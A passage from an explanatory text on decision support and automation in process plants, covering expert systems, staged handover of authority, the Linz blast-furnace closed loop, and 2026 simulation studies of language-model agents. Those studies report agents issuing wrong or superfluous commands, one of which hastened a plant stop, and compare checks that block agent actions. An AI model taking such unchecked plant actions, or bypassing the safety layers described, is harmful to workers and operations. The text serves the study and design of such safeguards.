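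This last problem makes the timing of an answer important. Woods asked whether a machine's solution would widen an operator's search for explanations or narrow it further, but he had no data. Either seems possible. A diagnosis of "outer-ring damage" might remind an operator who was thinking only about grease that bearings wear out. It might also stop an operator from checking the coupling between the motor and the compressor, which can also produce strong vibration. A plant can test this by giving operators old cases in which the system was wrong, showing half the operators the system's answer at the start and the other half only after they have written down their own.

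### Passive technicians and controlling advisers

*Human Interaction with an Intelligent Machine* (Roth, Bennett and Woods, 1987) reports the study that Knee and Schryver described. In that study, technicians who only followed an expert system's directions did worse because they were too passive to help with unforeseen faults.

In the compressor with a new eight-ball bearing, for example, outer-ring damage produces a peak at 160 Hz, but the rule still checks for one at 180 Hz. A passive technician correctly reports no peak at 180 Hz and moves on to the program's next question. An active technician gives the same reading but also notices the strong peak at 160 Hz, wonders what has changed and looks up the part number, which makes it possible to correct the diagnosis.

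The result supports the argument about the machine expert, but not independently, because Woods took part in both. The passive technicians may also have been less skilled, which would explain some of the difference. A plant cannot safely assume that telling people to be more active will solve the problem. The technician also needs access to the whole spectrum and a way to change the course of the diagnosis.

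Similar trouble occurs when both the adviser and the user are people. Woods describes studies from 1980 in which Alty and Coombs observed university computer users asking specialists for help. In the unsatisfactory meetings, the adviser took control, asked for particular facts, thought about them and gave a solution with little explanation. This usually solved a problem, but often only the immediate one and not the user's real problem.

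In the more successful meetings, the adviser and user shared control and used facts from both sides to define the problem better. But these users were experienced, so their knowledge may have mattered as much as the adviser's manner. University computing also differs greatly from running a plant at night, when there may be no time to redefine the problem. The studies are better evidence about what advice should contain. According to Woods, a good adviser can answer questions such as what would happen after an action, what side effects it has and what must be true before it can work. The compressor's "check first" line covers one of these questions.

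### What a critique needs from the operator

The early critiquing programs that Woods cites came from medicine. Miller's ATTENDING commented on a physician's management plan, and Langlotz and Shortliffe adapted a consultation program to do the same. Woods presents both as promising designs but reports no trial of either, so they show that engineers could build a critic but not that it improved physicians' decisions.

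A calculation can show when a critique could help. A critique mainly reveals disagreements, which the operator then has to settle. Suppose the system alone identifies 80 of 100 faults correctly, its errors are unrelated to the operator's, and any fault that both get wrong stays wrong. If the operator alone identifies 70 correctly, both are right on 0.8 × 0.7 × 100 = 56 faults, and exactly one is right on 38. To match the system's 80, the operator has to settle 24 of those 38 disagreements correctly.

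| Faults the operator gets right alone | Both right | Only one right | Disagreements to settle correctly to match the better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 72 | 26 | 18 (69%) |
| 70 | 56 | 38 | 24 (63%) |
| 50 | 40 | 50 | 40 (80%) |

Settling each disagreement by coin toss would give a result below the better of the two in every row. The required share is lowest for the operator who gets 70 faults right alone. The least skilled operator has to settle four in five disagreements correctly. That is a lot to expect from someone who is right only half the time, so this operator would probably do better to follow the system's answer. The best operator could reach 98 correct diagnoses with perfect judgement, but would fall below 90 by giving way to the system too often.

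Real results would probably be worse than these figures. If the operator and the system rely on the same faulty probe, they make the same mistake and the critique doesn't catch it. The calculation also leaves out the time operators spend answering objections to correct diagnoses. A plant can reduce this time by having the program comment only when a mismatch would change the decision.

### AEGIS: six roles in a refinery

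The Abnormal Event Guidance and Information System (AEGIS) was a large project that combined diagnosis, plans and organised displays in a single system. After a 1989 accident at an American petrochemical plant cost 1.6 billion dollars, the control-system maker Honeywell and seven of the largest petrochemical companies formed a research consortium on what they called abnormal situations. AEGIS was its main project. According to the ASM Consortium, the US government contributed 8.1 million dollars and the members 8.5 million.

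*Managing Abnormal Situations II*, by Bullemer, Cochran and colleagues, describes a plan for six groups of programs to exchange short messages in a shared vocabulary based on operators' own concepts, such as situations, goals, plans and actions.

| Role | Its job | What operators could do |
|---|---|---|
| State Estimator | Reduce thousands of readings to a few statements, such as "valve 32 is stuck 24% open", each with a degree of certainty | Inspect the reasons, add observations, request an analysis |
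| Goal Setter | Propose goals in order of priority | View the goals; change or withdraw them if management allows |
| Planner | Build a sequence of actions, mainly from stored procedures | Authorise, forbid or halt a plan; change its steps or their order |
| Executor | Send commands to the control system and tasks to people, and check each step | Start or confirm an action; move a task between person and machine |
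| Communicator | Choose what to show to whom and on which device | Request information or enter their intentions |
| Monitor | Track how well the other programs work | Read its assessment and add their own |

This design gave operators far more influence than the machine expert does. They could correct a bad step at any stage instead of having to accept or reject the whole plan at the end. Bullemer and colleagues expected the Planner to work from incomplete models of the plant and relied on operators to criticise its plans, which reverses the usual critiquing arrangement. Operators must again be able to recognise a poor solution, but now during an emergency.

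Operators could also create their own alerts. In an ordinary control room, engineers set the alarm limits in advance, so during a disturbance the crew may get too many alarms or too few. With AEGIS, an operator restarting the compressor could ask for an alert if vibration passed 6 mm/s in the next half hour. The system could create alerts too, an arrangement Bullemer and colleagues called mixed initiative.

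One of their examples shows why an operator needs to see the consequences of a fault on the screen, as well as its probability, to decide whether to act. The State Estimator gives a probability of 0.125 to a runaway reaction in a vessel. Quenching the reaction would take the process off line for two to four hours, but waiting more than 15 minutes could ruin a 100,000-dollar reactor. They leave open whether the Goal Setter should act on such odds. If the only loss were the reactor, waiting would have an expected cost of 0.125 × 100,000 = 12,500 dollars, so quenching would be worthwhile whenever the lost production cost less than that. A danger to people would justify quenching even if the lost production cost much more.

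The researchers completed the first prototype in 1996, connected it to a simulated refinery unit and tested it in 22 scenarios. Some faults moved a reading by up to 15% of its range in a minute, while others took an hour. The prototype consistently identified the problems, and on average it recognised the slow ones before the reading had drifted by 5%. This was a test of the system alone. By 1997 a second prototype covered more than 700 pieces of equipment and 4,500 possible malfunctions, so 22 scenarios could sample only a tiny part of what such a system has to diagnose.

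Planning was further behind. In 1997 Bullemer and colleagues still had to integrate all the work on planning and response, refine the diagnosis and make the system easier to install at other plants. Operators from the member companies had begun a trial of the second prototype to find out whether they handled disturbances better with it than with ordinary control systems.

### What reached the plant

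The ASM Consortium's *Effective Automation to Improve Operator Performance* (2007) reports that NOVA Chemicals based the displays of a new ethylene plant on the interface of the AEGIS prototype. The plant started up in September 2000. Its displays gave operators organised information without AEGIS's automatic goals and plans. Operators could see an overview of the whole unit and open linked windows with more detail, and trends, alarms and procedures were in the same system.

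An older, nearly identical ethylene unit stood on the same site, and both units had accurate simulators. The consortium compared 10 operators from the older unit, who worked with traditional displays, with 11 from the new one. Each group used its own unit's simulator and the displays it was familiar with.

| Scenario | Noticed before an alarm, old displays | Noticed before an alarm, new displays | Resolved, old displays | Resolved, new displays |
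|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 27% | 60% | 100% |
| 4 | 10% | 82% | 70% | 100% |
| 7 | 10% | 82% | 80% | 91% |
| 8 | 20% | 0% | 70% | 81% |
| Average | 10% | 48% | 70% | 93% |

The ASM Consortium gives the last average as 96%, but its four results average 93%. Either figure is a large improvement over 70%. Nobody who used the new displays noticed scenario 8 before the alarm, but more of them resolved it afterwards.

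The size of the improvement is uncertain. The operators were not randomly assigned to the displays, and NOVA had trained the new unit's crew extensively on simulators before it opened, which may have helped them in a simulator test. The two groups had similar experience, although the older unit's operators were qualified in more areas. The consortium also tested its own design and used only four of eight candidate scenarios. Even so, testing crews on their own equipment is closer to industrial work than testing students at a screen, and the result makes a well-organised display a strong alternative to an automatic diagnosis.

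Honeywell has since returned to the idea of supplying expertise directly. In 2026 it announced Experion Cognition, a control-room product that will delegate cognitive tasks to autonomous agents, according to ERP Today's *Honeywell Pushes Industrial AI into Control Rooms and OT Cybersecurity*. Honeywell expects this to let less experienced operators run a plant with knowledge comparable to a veteran's, but whether they can depends on a problem that Woods raised in 1985, because these operators are also the least able to recognise an agent's mistakes.

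### Chat or dashboard

Language models have made answers much easier to get, since a manager can type a question about a factory's data instead of searching through charts. In *Neither Replacement nor Panacea*, Figliè, Caputo and colleagues (2026) compared the two methods with 134 industrial decision-makers, mostly middle managers in manufacturing. Each used either a chat program or a dashboard to examine the same year of simulated factory data. The chat program combined OpenAI's GPT-4o model with functions that fetched machine signals, alarms and maintenance records.

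Everyone did three tasks, from the easiest to the hardest. Accuracy is a score from 0 to 1, with partial credit for reasonable choices.

| Task | Accuracy, chat | Accuracy, dashboard | Time, chat | Time, dashboard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the day in May when the factory consumed most | 0.933 | 0.857 | 81 s | 118 s |
| Choose the best two cutting machines for an automatic power-down feature | 0.866 | 0.827 | 209 s | 181 s |
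| Assign three specialist crews to machines from different families | 0.470 | 0.502 | 380 s | 339 s |

On the easiest task, chat users were reliably faster than dashboard users. Their accuracy was also 0.077 higher (95% confidence interval 0.019 to 0.134), but Figliè and colleagues found no reliable accuracy difference on any single task in a further check. The dashboard's small lead on the hardest task was not reliable in either analysis. There is stronger evidence that chat became less accurate relative to the dashboard as the tasks got harder, with a drop of 0.109 between the easiest and hardest tasks (interval 0.028 to 0.188).

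Chat users reported less mental effort on a standard workload questionnaire. This advantage persisted on the hardest task, but was less than half as large as on the easiest. A manager could therefore find a difficult decision easier with chat without making a better one. Engineers who choose an interface because its users report less effort should separately measure the quality of those users' decisions.

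Figliè and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from what stays visible. A manager looking for one day in May needs a single fact, which one sentence can supply. Assigning three crews requires comparing many machines on downtime, quality, cost and other measures. A dashboard keeps these figures on the screen, whereas a chat user has to remember earlier replies or scroll back to them. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not test it directly. Pasting may also account for some of the time saved, since 29 of the 64 chat users pasted at least part of a task into the program, and they finished faster than the others.

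The fixed order of the tasks makes the comparison harder to interpret. Dashboard users may have improved only because they had learned where everything was by the third task. Chat may also have done worse on hard tasks because GPT-4o was weak at them, in which case a newer model could change the result. The experiment ran online with static data, so nobody faced a reading that changed halfway through a decision. Participants were managers doing short analyses, which is a different problem from the one a shift operator faces when a bearing runs hot.

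Accuracy on the harder tasks means agreement with a formula. For the maintenance crew, the researchers gave 40% of the weight to lost availability, 40% to downtime, 15% to alarms and 5% to how much the plant used the machine. A manager who cared more about alarms could make a sensible choice and still score lower. One of the researchers also held a senior post at Zerynth, whose industrial analytics platform served as a model for parts of the dashboard, although the company had no role in the study's design or analysis.

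Participants were no more willing to act on the chat program's information alone than on the dashboard's. They were more willing to rely on chat if they could check it with another analytical tool. These were stated intentions on a new questionnaire, so they are weak evidence of what people would do. They fit the proposal by Figliè and colleagues to combine the two, with a chat program that answers a question and opens the chart behind the answer. The experiment did not test this combination, and switching between the two could take extra time.

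Chat suits a question such as "When did the compressor's vibration last pass 7 mm/s?" because the answer is one date that the operator can check on a graph. To decide whether to stop the compressor, the operator needs to see the vibration trend, the greasing record and the state of the standby machine together.

### Matching the form to the situation

An answer saves effort only if checking it takes less work than finding it. Suppose the operator needs 20 minutes to diagnose the compressor from scratch. If the system reports a blocked inlet filter, the operator can confirm this in one minute by reading a pressure gauge beside the filter, which saves 19 minutes. But if the system reports early damage to the outer ring, the operator may need the full 20 minutes to examine the spectrum and the machine's history, in which case the answer saves time only if the operator skips the check.

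The operator's available time and expertise limit which kind of help is useful. A critique is useless to someone who has no diagnosis to enter, and a page of trends may only confuse a new operator. If the operator cannot detect a wrong answer, even with a quick measurement, the system should recommend a step that is safe under several diagnoses, such as reducing the load, while someone with more knowledge takes over the case.

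The table combines these considerations. Its recommendations are judgements based on limited evidence, so a plant should test them on its own past cases before building the screens.

| Time available | Operator's expertise | Recognising a wrong answer | Suitable form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds | Any | Any | None of the three, because nobody can read and judge advice in time |
| Minutes | Low | Easy | An answer with one quick check, such as a gauge to read |
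| Minutes | Low | Hard | A safe first step, then a call to a technician |
| Minutes | High | Easy | An answer beside the two or three readings that support it |
| Minutes | High | Hard | A prepared display of trends, recent work and consequences |
| An hour or more | Low | Easy | An answer with a guided series of checks |
| An hour or more | Low | Hard | Organised information for a specialist, who makes the diagnosis |
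| An hour or more | High | Easy | An answer, with the full evidence one click away |
| An hour or more | High | Hard | Organised information first, then a critique of the operator's diagnosis |

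## Moving from advice to automatic action

Whichever form of help the designer chooses, the operator still carries out the decision. Plant managers may want the system to act by itself when a person would be too slow, or when the same small decision comes up many times a shift. They can give the system this authority in steps and take it back if something goes wrong.

### Five steps

The steps resemble the levels of automation described earlier, but each has a test for entering it and a list of events that end it. The criteria are based on engineering judgement, and a plant has to add its own numbers.

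| Step | What happens | Evidence needed to move on | Events that send the system back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run unseen | The system records its conclusions, but nobody on shift sees them | Correct conclusions on confirmed faults and on healthy machines, including during start-ups | A corrected rule starts its trial again |
| Advise | The operator sees the recommendation and acts | Better decisions than before; a known reason for most refusals | A costly mistake that operators followed; a jump in refusals |
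| Act after approval | The operator confirms and the system sends the command | Every command reaches the right equipment with the value on the screen; operators reject planted errors in exercises | A wrong or repeated command; approval of an obvious error |
| Act within limits | The system makes small, reversible changes by itself | Steady results in all normal conditions; correct behaviour when a sensor fails | The system keeps reaching its limits; one of its actions causes a safety shutdown |
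| Act in closed loop | The system acts over the full approved range | Regular checks that the results are still as good | Any event above; new equipment, materials or rules |

Running a system unseen is safe, but testing it this way takes a long time when faults are rare. To show with 95% confidence that the system misses fewer than 5% of faults, engineers need to see it catch 59 faults in a row, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. If the compressor has a fault in 2% of checks, this takes about 2,950 checks, or eight years at one check a day. With ten similar compressors, engineers could collect the same evidence in about ten months. They can also replay recordings of old faults.

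An unseen trial cannot show what effects the system's actions would have had. If the crew stops the compressor on Tuesday and the system would have waited until Wednesday, nobody finds out whether the shaft would have lasted until then.

While a system only advises, plant staff learn from the recommendations that operators reject. For example, the false warnings after greasing annoyed the operator but did not stop production. In a closed loop, the same faulty rule would have stopped production each time, at a cost of 40,000 euros.

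Approval adds a command from the system to the machine, so engineers have to test that the command reaches the right compressor exactly once. They also need to know whether operators check proposals before approving them, since an operator who has confirmed fifty correct proposals in a row may have checked all of them or none.

The fourth step depends on finding an action that is small and easy to undo. The compressor system might lower the load by up to 10% without the operator's approval, at most twice a shift, but still need approval for a full stop. A stop is rare, expensive and hard to undo, so plants could keep it at the approval step permanently.

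How quickly a system loses authority can also vary with the cause. If a sensor fails, the software has to withdraw the affected action at once, leave the machine in a defined state and alert an operator who can take over. After a bearing or rule is changed, the earlier evidence applies to a different machine or rule, so the action should go back to the stage where it runs unseen, but an engineer has time to arrange this.

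### The blast furnace at Linz

A blast furnace turns iron ore into liquid iron. Plants load it from the top with layers of ore and coke, a fuel made from coal, and many also inject coal near the bottom. An average furnace produces about 8,000 tonnes of iron a day and uses about 4,000 tonnes of coke, according to Klinger, Kronberger and colleagues in *Expert Systems Controlling the Iron Making Process in Closed Loop Operation*. Restarting a furnace after a shutdown is difficult and very costly.

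The furnace also responds slowly. A change in the coke takes five to eight hours to have an effect, and a change in the injected coal takes 1.5 to 3 hours. An operator who sees no result after two hours may add more coke and overshoot.

The expert system for Furnace A at VOEST-ALPINE Stahl in Linz, Austria, is an early example of a knowledge-based system that moved from advice to action. *Automatic Blast Furnace Operation by Closed-Loop Expert System* (Druckenhammer, Scholz and colleagues, 2000) reports that the plant ran the system in advisory mode from 1992 and decided in December 1996 to let it make changes automatically. The system then controlled the coke rate, steam injection and slag basicity, among other things, without operator action. Slag is the molten waste that leaves the furnace with the iron. Its basicity (in the simplest definition, the ratio of lime to silica) has to stay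 near a target so that the slag flows well and carries impurities out.

The plant builder VAI had developed the system with the steelworks and sold it to other companies as VAiron. By 2010, according to Klinger and colleagues, the software package that includes it was used to produce more than 10% of the world's liquid iron.

### What the system did and what operators kept

One log entry that Klinger and colleagues reproduce shows how the system allows for the furnace's delayed response. The slag's basicity was 1.154 and the target was 0.975. The rules gave a change of −0.060, but earlier changes amounting to −0.017 had not yet taken effect. The system subtracted these to get −0.043, which was within the limit of 0.050 for a single change. It still made no proposal, because nobody had tapped the furnace since its last proposal, so there was no new result to react to.

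In another example, a single fuel change could not exceed 10 kg per tonne of iron, and the changes still working their way through the furnace could not total more than 15 kg. The software also checked whether each measurement was recent and plausible before using it, for instance by comparing the measured humidity of the air blast with a value calculated from the steam supply. If an action lacked valid data, the log listed what was missing.

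Operators had a set time, typically between 1 and 30 minutes, to confirm or reject each action the system proposed. If nobody answered, the system carried out the actions that engineers had set to closed loop and suspended those in advisory mode. Engineers chose the mode separately for each action, so the system could adjust a furnace's slag automatically but still need approval to add more coal. People also set the targets for iron temperature, silicon content and basicity.

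These details come from accounts of the later product, and the settings at Linz in 1996 may have differed. In the later product, "closed loop" meant that the system acted within limits and the operator had a chance to object.

In *Risk- & Knowledge Management with Blast Furnace Process Optimization System*, Bettinger, Fritschek and colleagues (2018) add that an operator who rejected a proposal had to enter a reason, which engineers used to tune the rules. Bettinger and colleagues were cautious about letting the system tune itself, because a learning program might pick up unwanted behaviour and suddenly take a critical action. In terms of the five steps, each time a program rewrites its own rules, its earlier trial results go out of date.

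### Did closed loop save coke?

Klinger and colleagues, all at the supplier, compare three types of blast-furnace system. Systems that only raised alarms and made forecasts had no measurable effect on stability, and operators did not fully accept them. Operators accepted advisory systems very well. These systems made work more consistent across shifts but did not cut costs significantly. They report that only closed-loop systems brought a proven and significant saving.

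They explain that many corrections have to be made together. Adding coke also changes the silicon in the iron, which requires a change in the slag. If a system proposed frequent small adjustments of this kind, operators would spend all day confirming them. Operators also tend to run the furnace hotter than necessary because they fear that the iron at the bottom will freeze, and the extra heat uses more coke. The supplier claims that closed-loop control lets a plant run safely closer to the limit.

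The typical saving, in both supplier accounts, is between 5 and 15 kg of fuel per tonne of iron. Klinger and colleagues give one measured example, from a South African customer:

| | Fuel per tonne of iron |
|---|---|
| Reference period | 509.0 kg |
| Average with the system, excluding April | 495.3 kg |
| Saving printed on the chart | 14.7 kg |
| Saving from the two figures above | 13.7 kg |

Either way, the plant used a little under 3% less fuel. Klinger and colleagues calculate that cutting fuel use by 15 kg per tonne would save 6 million euros a year for a furnace that makes 2 million tonnes a year, with coke at 200 euros a tonne. The same calculation gives about 5.5 million euros for a cut of 13.7 kg and 2 million for a cut at the bottom of the typical range.

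The example doesn't show how much of the saving came from closed-loop operation. The saving was measured against a period without the software package, so it includes the effects of the package's process models and data checks as well as the expert system. Some of it could also have come from a lower temperature target, which operators could have adopted with an advisory system. Klinger and colleagues attribute the result mainly to very close cooperation between the companies, which another customer may not have.

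Bettinger and colleagues report that the iron's temperature and silicon content varied less from month to month and that productivity rose. Steadier iron is to be expected from frequent small corrections. A standardised way of running a furnace is not automatically the best one, as they also note, because a closed loop with a poor rule repeats the same mistake on every shift.

All three accounts come from the supplier, which traded as VAI, then Siemens VAI and later Primetals Technologies. One of the 2018 account's five writers worked for the steelworks, but the steelworks had helped develop the product, so that account is not independent either. A customer with no stake in the product could test the claim by running the same furnace in advisory mode and in closed loop for two-week periods in random order, with the same temperature target throughout. Excluding the first day after each switch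 should keep the slow response of the coke from blurring the result much.

### Three layers of control

VAiron calculated new target weights for the coke and sent them to the plant's basic automation, which did the charging. This division of work is common in process plants, which also have a third layer separate from both.

| Layer | Its job | On the compressor |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge-based system | Choose a new target or a change of equipment | Lower the load to 80% |
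| Ordinary controller | Hold a measurement at its target | Adjust the inlet valve until the load is 80% |
| Safety shutdown system | Force the machine into a safe state at a fixed limit | Cut the power above 11 mm/s |

The safety shutdown system should have its own sensors and logic, and it should be able to override all other controls. The simulated chemical plant in *OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026) shows why. A controller normally holds the plant's reactor at 3.0 bar by opening or closing a hydrogen vent. At 4.0 bar, a protective function stops the heating and opens the vent fully.

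One of the simulated faults makes the controller's pressure sensor read 1.2 bar too low. At the normal pressure of 3.0 bar, the sensor reads 1.8, so the controller closes the vent to raise the pressure. It would stop raising the pressure only at a true 4.2 bar, where the faulty sensor reads 3.0. The protective function measures the true pressure separately, so it acts at 4.0 bar. If it shared the faulty sensor, it would receive a normal reading and do nothing.

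Sharing a sensor between the knowledge-based system and the shutdown system can remove most of the protection. Suppose the knowledge-based system gives one dangerous command a year, and the shutdown system fails one time in 100 when the plant needs it. If the failures are unrelated, a dangerous command gets through about once in 100 years. Now suppose a tenth of the dangerous commands come from a faulty shared sensor that also stops the shutdown system from detecting the danger. The rate becomes 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.109 a year, or about once in nine years.

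Likewise, a knowledge-based system that can change a shutdown limit, or switch off the shutdown function during a false alarm, can disable the protection by making the kind of mistake the protection is meant to guard against. In the simulated plant, the language-model agents cannot change the limits or override the protective commands.

Even an independent shutdown system has limits. It can signal the vent to open, but in the simulation a damaged vent valve opens only 20% of the way. The system covers only the hazards its designers foresaw, and every shutdown interrupts production. If operators rely on it to catch an agent's routine mistakes, the plant will stop often, and eventually the shutdown system will fail when the agent has also made a mistake.

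### Language-model agents and simulated faults

Ordinary controllers handle small disturbances, and the safety system handles dangerous ones. For disturbances in between, an operator has to start a spare pump, reduce the flow or find some other way to keep the plant running. Researchers have begun to test whether language-model agents can do this work.

In *From Detection to Action*, Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026) tested agents on two simulated units. In the first, a set of four connected tanks that mix liquids, copied from a laboratory unit in Hamburg, the agents switched pumps and valves on and off. In the second, a stirred reactor with a cooling jacket, they changed the targets of three ordinary controllers.

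One agent used a knowledge graph of the equipment, its limits and its permitted sequences to choose a state for the plant to return to. A second agent turned that choice into commands. A simulator ran the commands, and fixed rules checked the result against the operating limits. If the commands failed, the agents received the reason and tried again. If they found no acceptable plan in time, a fixed safety procedure took over, and the researchers counted the run as a failure.

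The table gives the successful runs out of ten for each fault, with two small models from OpenAI.

| Unit | Fault | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixing tanks | Pump failure | 10 | 10 |
| Mixing tanks | Weakened pump | 10 | 5 |
| Mixing tanks | Clogging | 10 | 10 |
| Mixing tanks | Faulty sensor | 10 | 6 |
| Mixing tanks | Leak | 10 | 10 |
| Reactor | Fouled cooling surface | 8 | 9 |
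| Reactor | Weakened pump | 10 | 10 |
| Reactor | Cooling valve stuck almost closed | 10 | 4 |

For the mixing tanks, the newer model therefore scored 50 out of 50 and the older one 41 out of 50. Vyas and colleagues give totals of 60 out of 60 and 51 out of 60, which seem to include ten runs without a fault. Average run times ranged from 33 to 52 seconds. That may be quick enough for a tank that fills over several minutes, but it is too slow for a machine that needs protection within a second.

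The older model never left out a necessary command, but it gave some that it should not have. With the weakened pump, it repeatedly switched on the main pump as well. Of the runs that needed correction, feedback fixed fewer than half of those with this fault and none of those with the stuck cooling valve. Another attempt helps when the model has made a slip, but it seems to help much less when the model has misunderstood the problem.

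The agents in the test were also told which fault had occurred, an advantage operators rarely have. The simulator could check a plan only against faults that somebody had already modelled. If an unexpected fault occurred, the agents would have neither the diagnosis nor the simulator's check.

### Checking an action before it happens

OperAItor is a harder test. Its simulated plant makes acetone and has eight ordinary controllers, 22 alarms, five pairs of main and spare pumps and 11 protective functions. Vyas and Mercangöz ran 20 cases with one, two or three faults. With no agent or operator to intervene, the plant stopped in 18 of them.

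The agents had to work from an uncertain diagnosis. A rule-based program ranked a true fault first in 14 of the 20 cases and among its top three in all of them. The language model then proposed up to three commands, such as starting a spare pump or reducing the feed. Vyas and Mercangöz compared five ways of treating the proposal:

- With no check, the plant carried out the first proposal in a valid format.
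- A second call to the same language model reviewed the proposal and accepted or rejected it.
- A simulator calculated the next 30 minutes with the proposed action and without it.
- Fixed rules, from a framework called ADMIT, required the agent to cite recorded plant data, name the hazard, follow the operating procedure and stay within its authority. The agent's own diagnosis did not count as evidence.
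- The last method applied the fixed rules first and then a 30-minute simulation.

The table shows how many of the 20 cases ended with the plant stopped.

| Language model | No check | Second language model | Simulator | Fixed rules | Rules and simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano, deciding every few minutes | 9 | 11 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| GPT-5 nano, deciding after new events | 7 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 7 |
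| Qwen3 8B | 7 | 7 | 7 | 8 | 7 |
| Mistral 7B | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 13 | 15 | 12 | 7 | 9 |

Agents prevented many stops even without a check, mostly by starting a spare pump. Checking mattered most for the agent that kept intervening and for the weakest model. The second language model gave the worst result in both of those rows. It reviewed a written description of the plant without calculating what would happen. It may also have shared the mistake in the proposal, because the same model had made it.

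Each case ran only once with each combination, so a difference of one or two stops means little. The number seven probably recurs because seven cases involved a loss of cooling or a leaking drum, and almost every agent failed on these. For the four cases with a loss of cooling, the researchers tried a range of single permitted actions, and none kept the plant within its limits. The best response in those cases may be to call for help or shut down in an orderly way.

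In one test, a leak was draining the drum that collects liquid at the top of a distillation column, and the unchecked agent made the problem worse by lowering the drum's target level. The controller then drew off more liquid, and the plant stopped 23 minutes into the test instead of 46. The agent's command was in the correct format and within the permitted range. With the simulator check, the plant reduced its throughput and kept enough liquid in the drum until the leak ended.

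Fixed rules can catch mistakes that a simulator misses. Suppose an agent proposes to start the standby compressor, which a fitter has dismantled. A rule that checks the maintenance log will block the command, while a simulator that assumes the compressor works will approve it. But rules cover only what somebody has written down, so an action can satisfy all of them and still make matters worse. In a separate test with 20 proposals designed to be unacceptable, the rules blocked 12.

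Llama's stops fell from 13 to 7 with fixed rules, but blocked mistakes cannot explain all of that improvement. In the four cases where a single pump failed, the unchecked model had proposed nothing, so there was nothing to block. With the rules, it started the spare pump within 2.5 minutes. The form the agent had to fill in, or the feedback after a rejection, may have led it to the right command. Vyas and Mercangöz did not separate these effects.

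Safer checks also take longer. When GPT-5 nano made decisions after new events, it took 8 seconds per decision without a check, 20 with a second model, 28 with fixed rules and 118 with the simulator. The researchers stopped the plant's clock while the agents worked, so these delays did not affect the results. In the fastest case, the plant stopped about seven minutes after a pump failed. In a separate test, the software took up to two minutes to confirm that fault, which would leave about five minutes for a decision. GPT-5 nano with the simulator would still decide in time, but Mistral 7B with the simulator took 405 seconds on average, so its answer would probably have come too late in a running plant.

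The simulator check also had the advantage of using an exact copy of the simulated plant, whereas no real plant has a perfect model of itself. The estimated savings are equally artificial. The checked agents other than Llama recovered $209,000 to $265,000 of a $399,000 loss, but about 90% of that loss comes from an assumed charge of $20,000 per stop.

On present evidence, a plant should apply fixed rules to every proposal, because they are quick and block forbidden commands the same way each time. It can add a simulation if there is time and engineers have compared the simulator with the plant. A second language model may find errors in a written explanation, but these results do not justify letting it release a command.

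### From the simulator to the plant

Neither group of researchers controlled a working plant. Under the five steps, the agents have passed part of the testing that should come before an unseen run. The next trial would be to connect an agent to live data, with its output hidden from the operators, and compare its proposals with what they did. The agent would then have to work in real time with drifting sensors and incomplete maintenance records.

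Factories are further along in using language models to advise than to act automatically. Bosch's maintenance assistant, for example, is used on an active production line but does not operate the equipment. Honeywell has announced agents for control rooms, but the announcement includes no results from plants.

The rules at Linz, by contrast, gave the same answer to the same readings, yet the plant ran them in advisory mode for at least four years before letting them act. A language model's supplier may also replace it within months. Each replacement changes the system that the plant tested, so the plant has reason to repeat at least the unseen run.

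### Keeping the language model out of the loop

A different design uses the language model only while engineers prepare the controller. Zong, Jia and He (2026), in *LLM-Guided Contextual Action Evaluation for Operational Decisions in Industrial Processes*, propose that it read the plant's manuals and procedures and turn them into short cards. Each card records an action, the measurement it affects, the direction of the effect and the delay. For a blast furnace, a card might read:

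```
Action:     increase coal injection
Affects:    iron temperature
Direction:  up
Delay:      1.5 to 3 hours
```

Engineers check the cards against the documents and then allow no further changes. A separate numerical program learns to control the process by trial and error, a method called reinforcement learning. The cards are meant to shorten its search, since it would otherwise have to discover from its own experiments that coal raises the temperature and how long this takes.

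The manual cannot show how strong an effect is today, so the program estimates this from recent readings. It gives each card a weight between 0 and 2:

weight = 2 / (1 + e^(−s))

Here *s* measures how well recent actions and responses match the relation on the card. With no recent evidence, *s* is 0 and the weight is 1, so the card keeps its normal strength. If the coal has had less effect than usual, the program can learn a negative *s*, which lowers the weight. The weight never falls below zero, so recent readings can weaken a documented effect but not reverse it.

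In operation, only the numerical program runs, so it doesn't have to wait for a language model, and nobody has to judge newly written proposals during a disturbance. Engineers can also find a wrong card and remove it before the controller uses it. But a missing or outdated manual still does damage, and the finished controller is as opaque as other learned programs. Zong and colleagues claim no safety guarantee. They propose a method and comparisons that could refute it, such as shuffling the cards to see whether performance drops, but they report no experiments.

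In *An LLM-Driven Workflow for Automated Process Control Strategy Generation and Tuning*, Luna Rueda, Hellgardt and colleagues (2026) had a language model write an ordinary controller for a simulated gas heater. The model chose which valve or heater should control which measurement, wrote the code and set up the tests. A separate tuning program then reduced the measure of control error by about 26.5% compared with the controller's first version. This result does not show whether a control engineer would have done better.

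Both designs give the plant a fixed program. Engineers can run it in the background for months before it controls anything, and the version they approve is the one that then runs. But such a controller can respond only to situations that its designers or its training covered. A new combination of faults would still go to the operator, or to an agent whose proposals somebody has to check.

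## Getting people to rely on the system when it is right

A person who checks a system's proposals improves decisions only by accepting the good proposals and rejecting the bad ones. An operator who rejects a proposal based on a faulty rule is doing the job well, though managers often describe refusals as a lack of trust. To find out whether operators reject the right proposals, a plant has to compare their decisions with what turned out to be true.

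### Trust and reliance

Trust is a belief that the system will help in an uncertain situation, whereas reliance is acting on its output. The two can differ, as when an operator distrusts a compressor's diagnosis program but follows it on a night shift because there is nobody else to ask. A colleague may praise the same program in a survey but rarely use it.

In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments in which people received advice from AI systems. They conclude that trust ratings do not show whether people follow the advice in the right cases. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.425 between how much participants said they relied on a system and how often they followed it, so the survey answers accounted for about 18% of the variation in behaviour. A plant that surveys its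 operators about trust therefore learns fairly little about what they do on shift.

### Counting two kinds of mistake

In an invented example, an inspector judges 100 painted car parts after seeing a system's advice to accept or reject each one. The plant already knows which parts are defective.

| | Inspector followed the advice | Inspector refused it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice was right | 68 | 12 | 80 |
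| Advice was wrong | 9 | 11 | 20 |

Under-reliance is the share of right advice that the inspector refused, and over-reliance is the share of wrong advice that the inspector followed:

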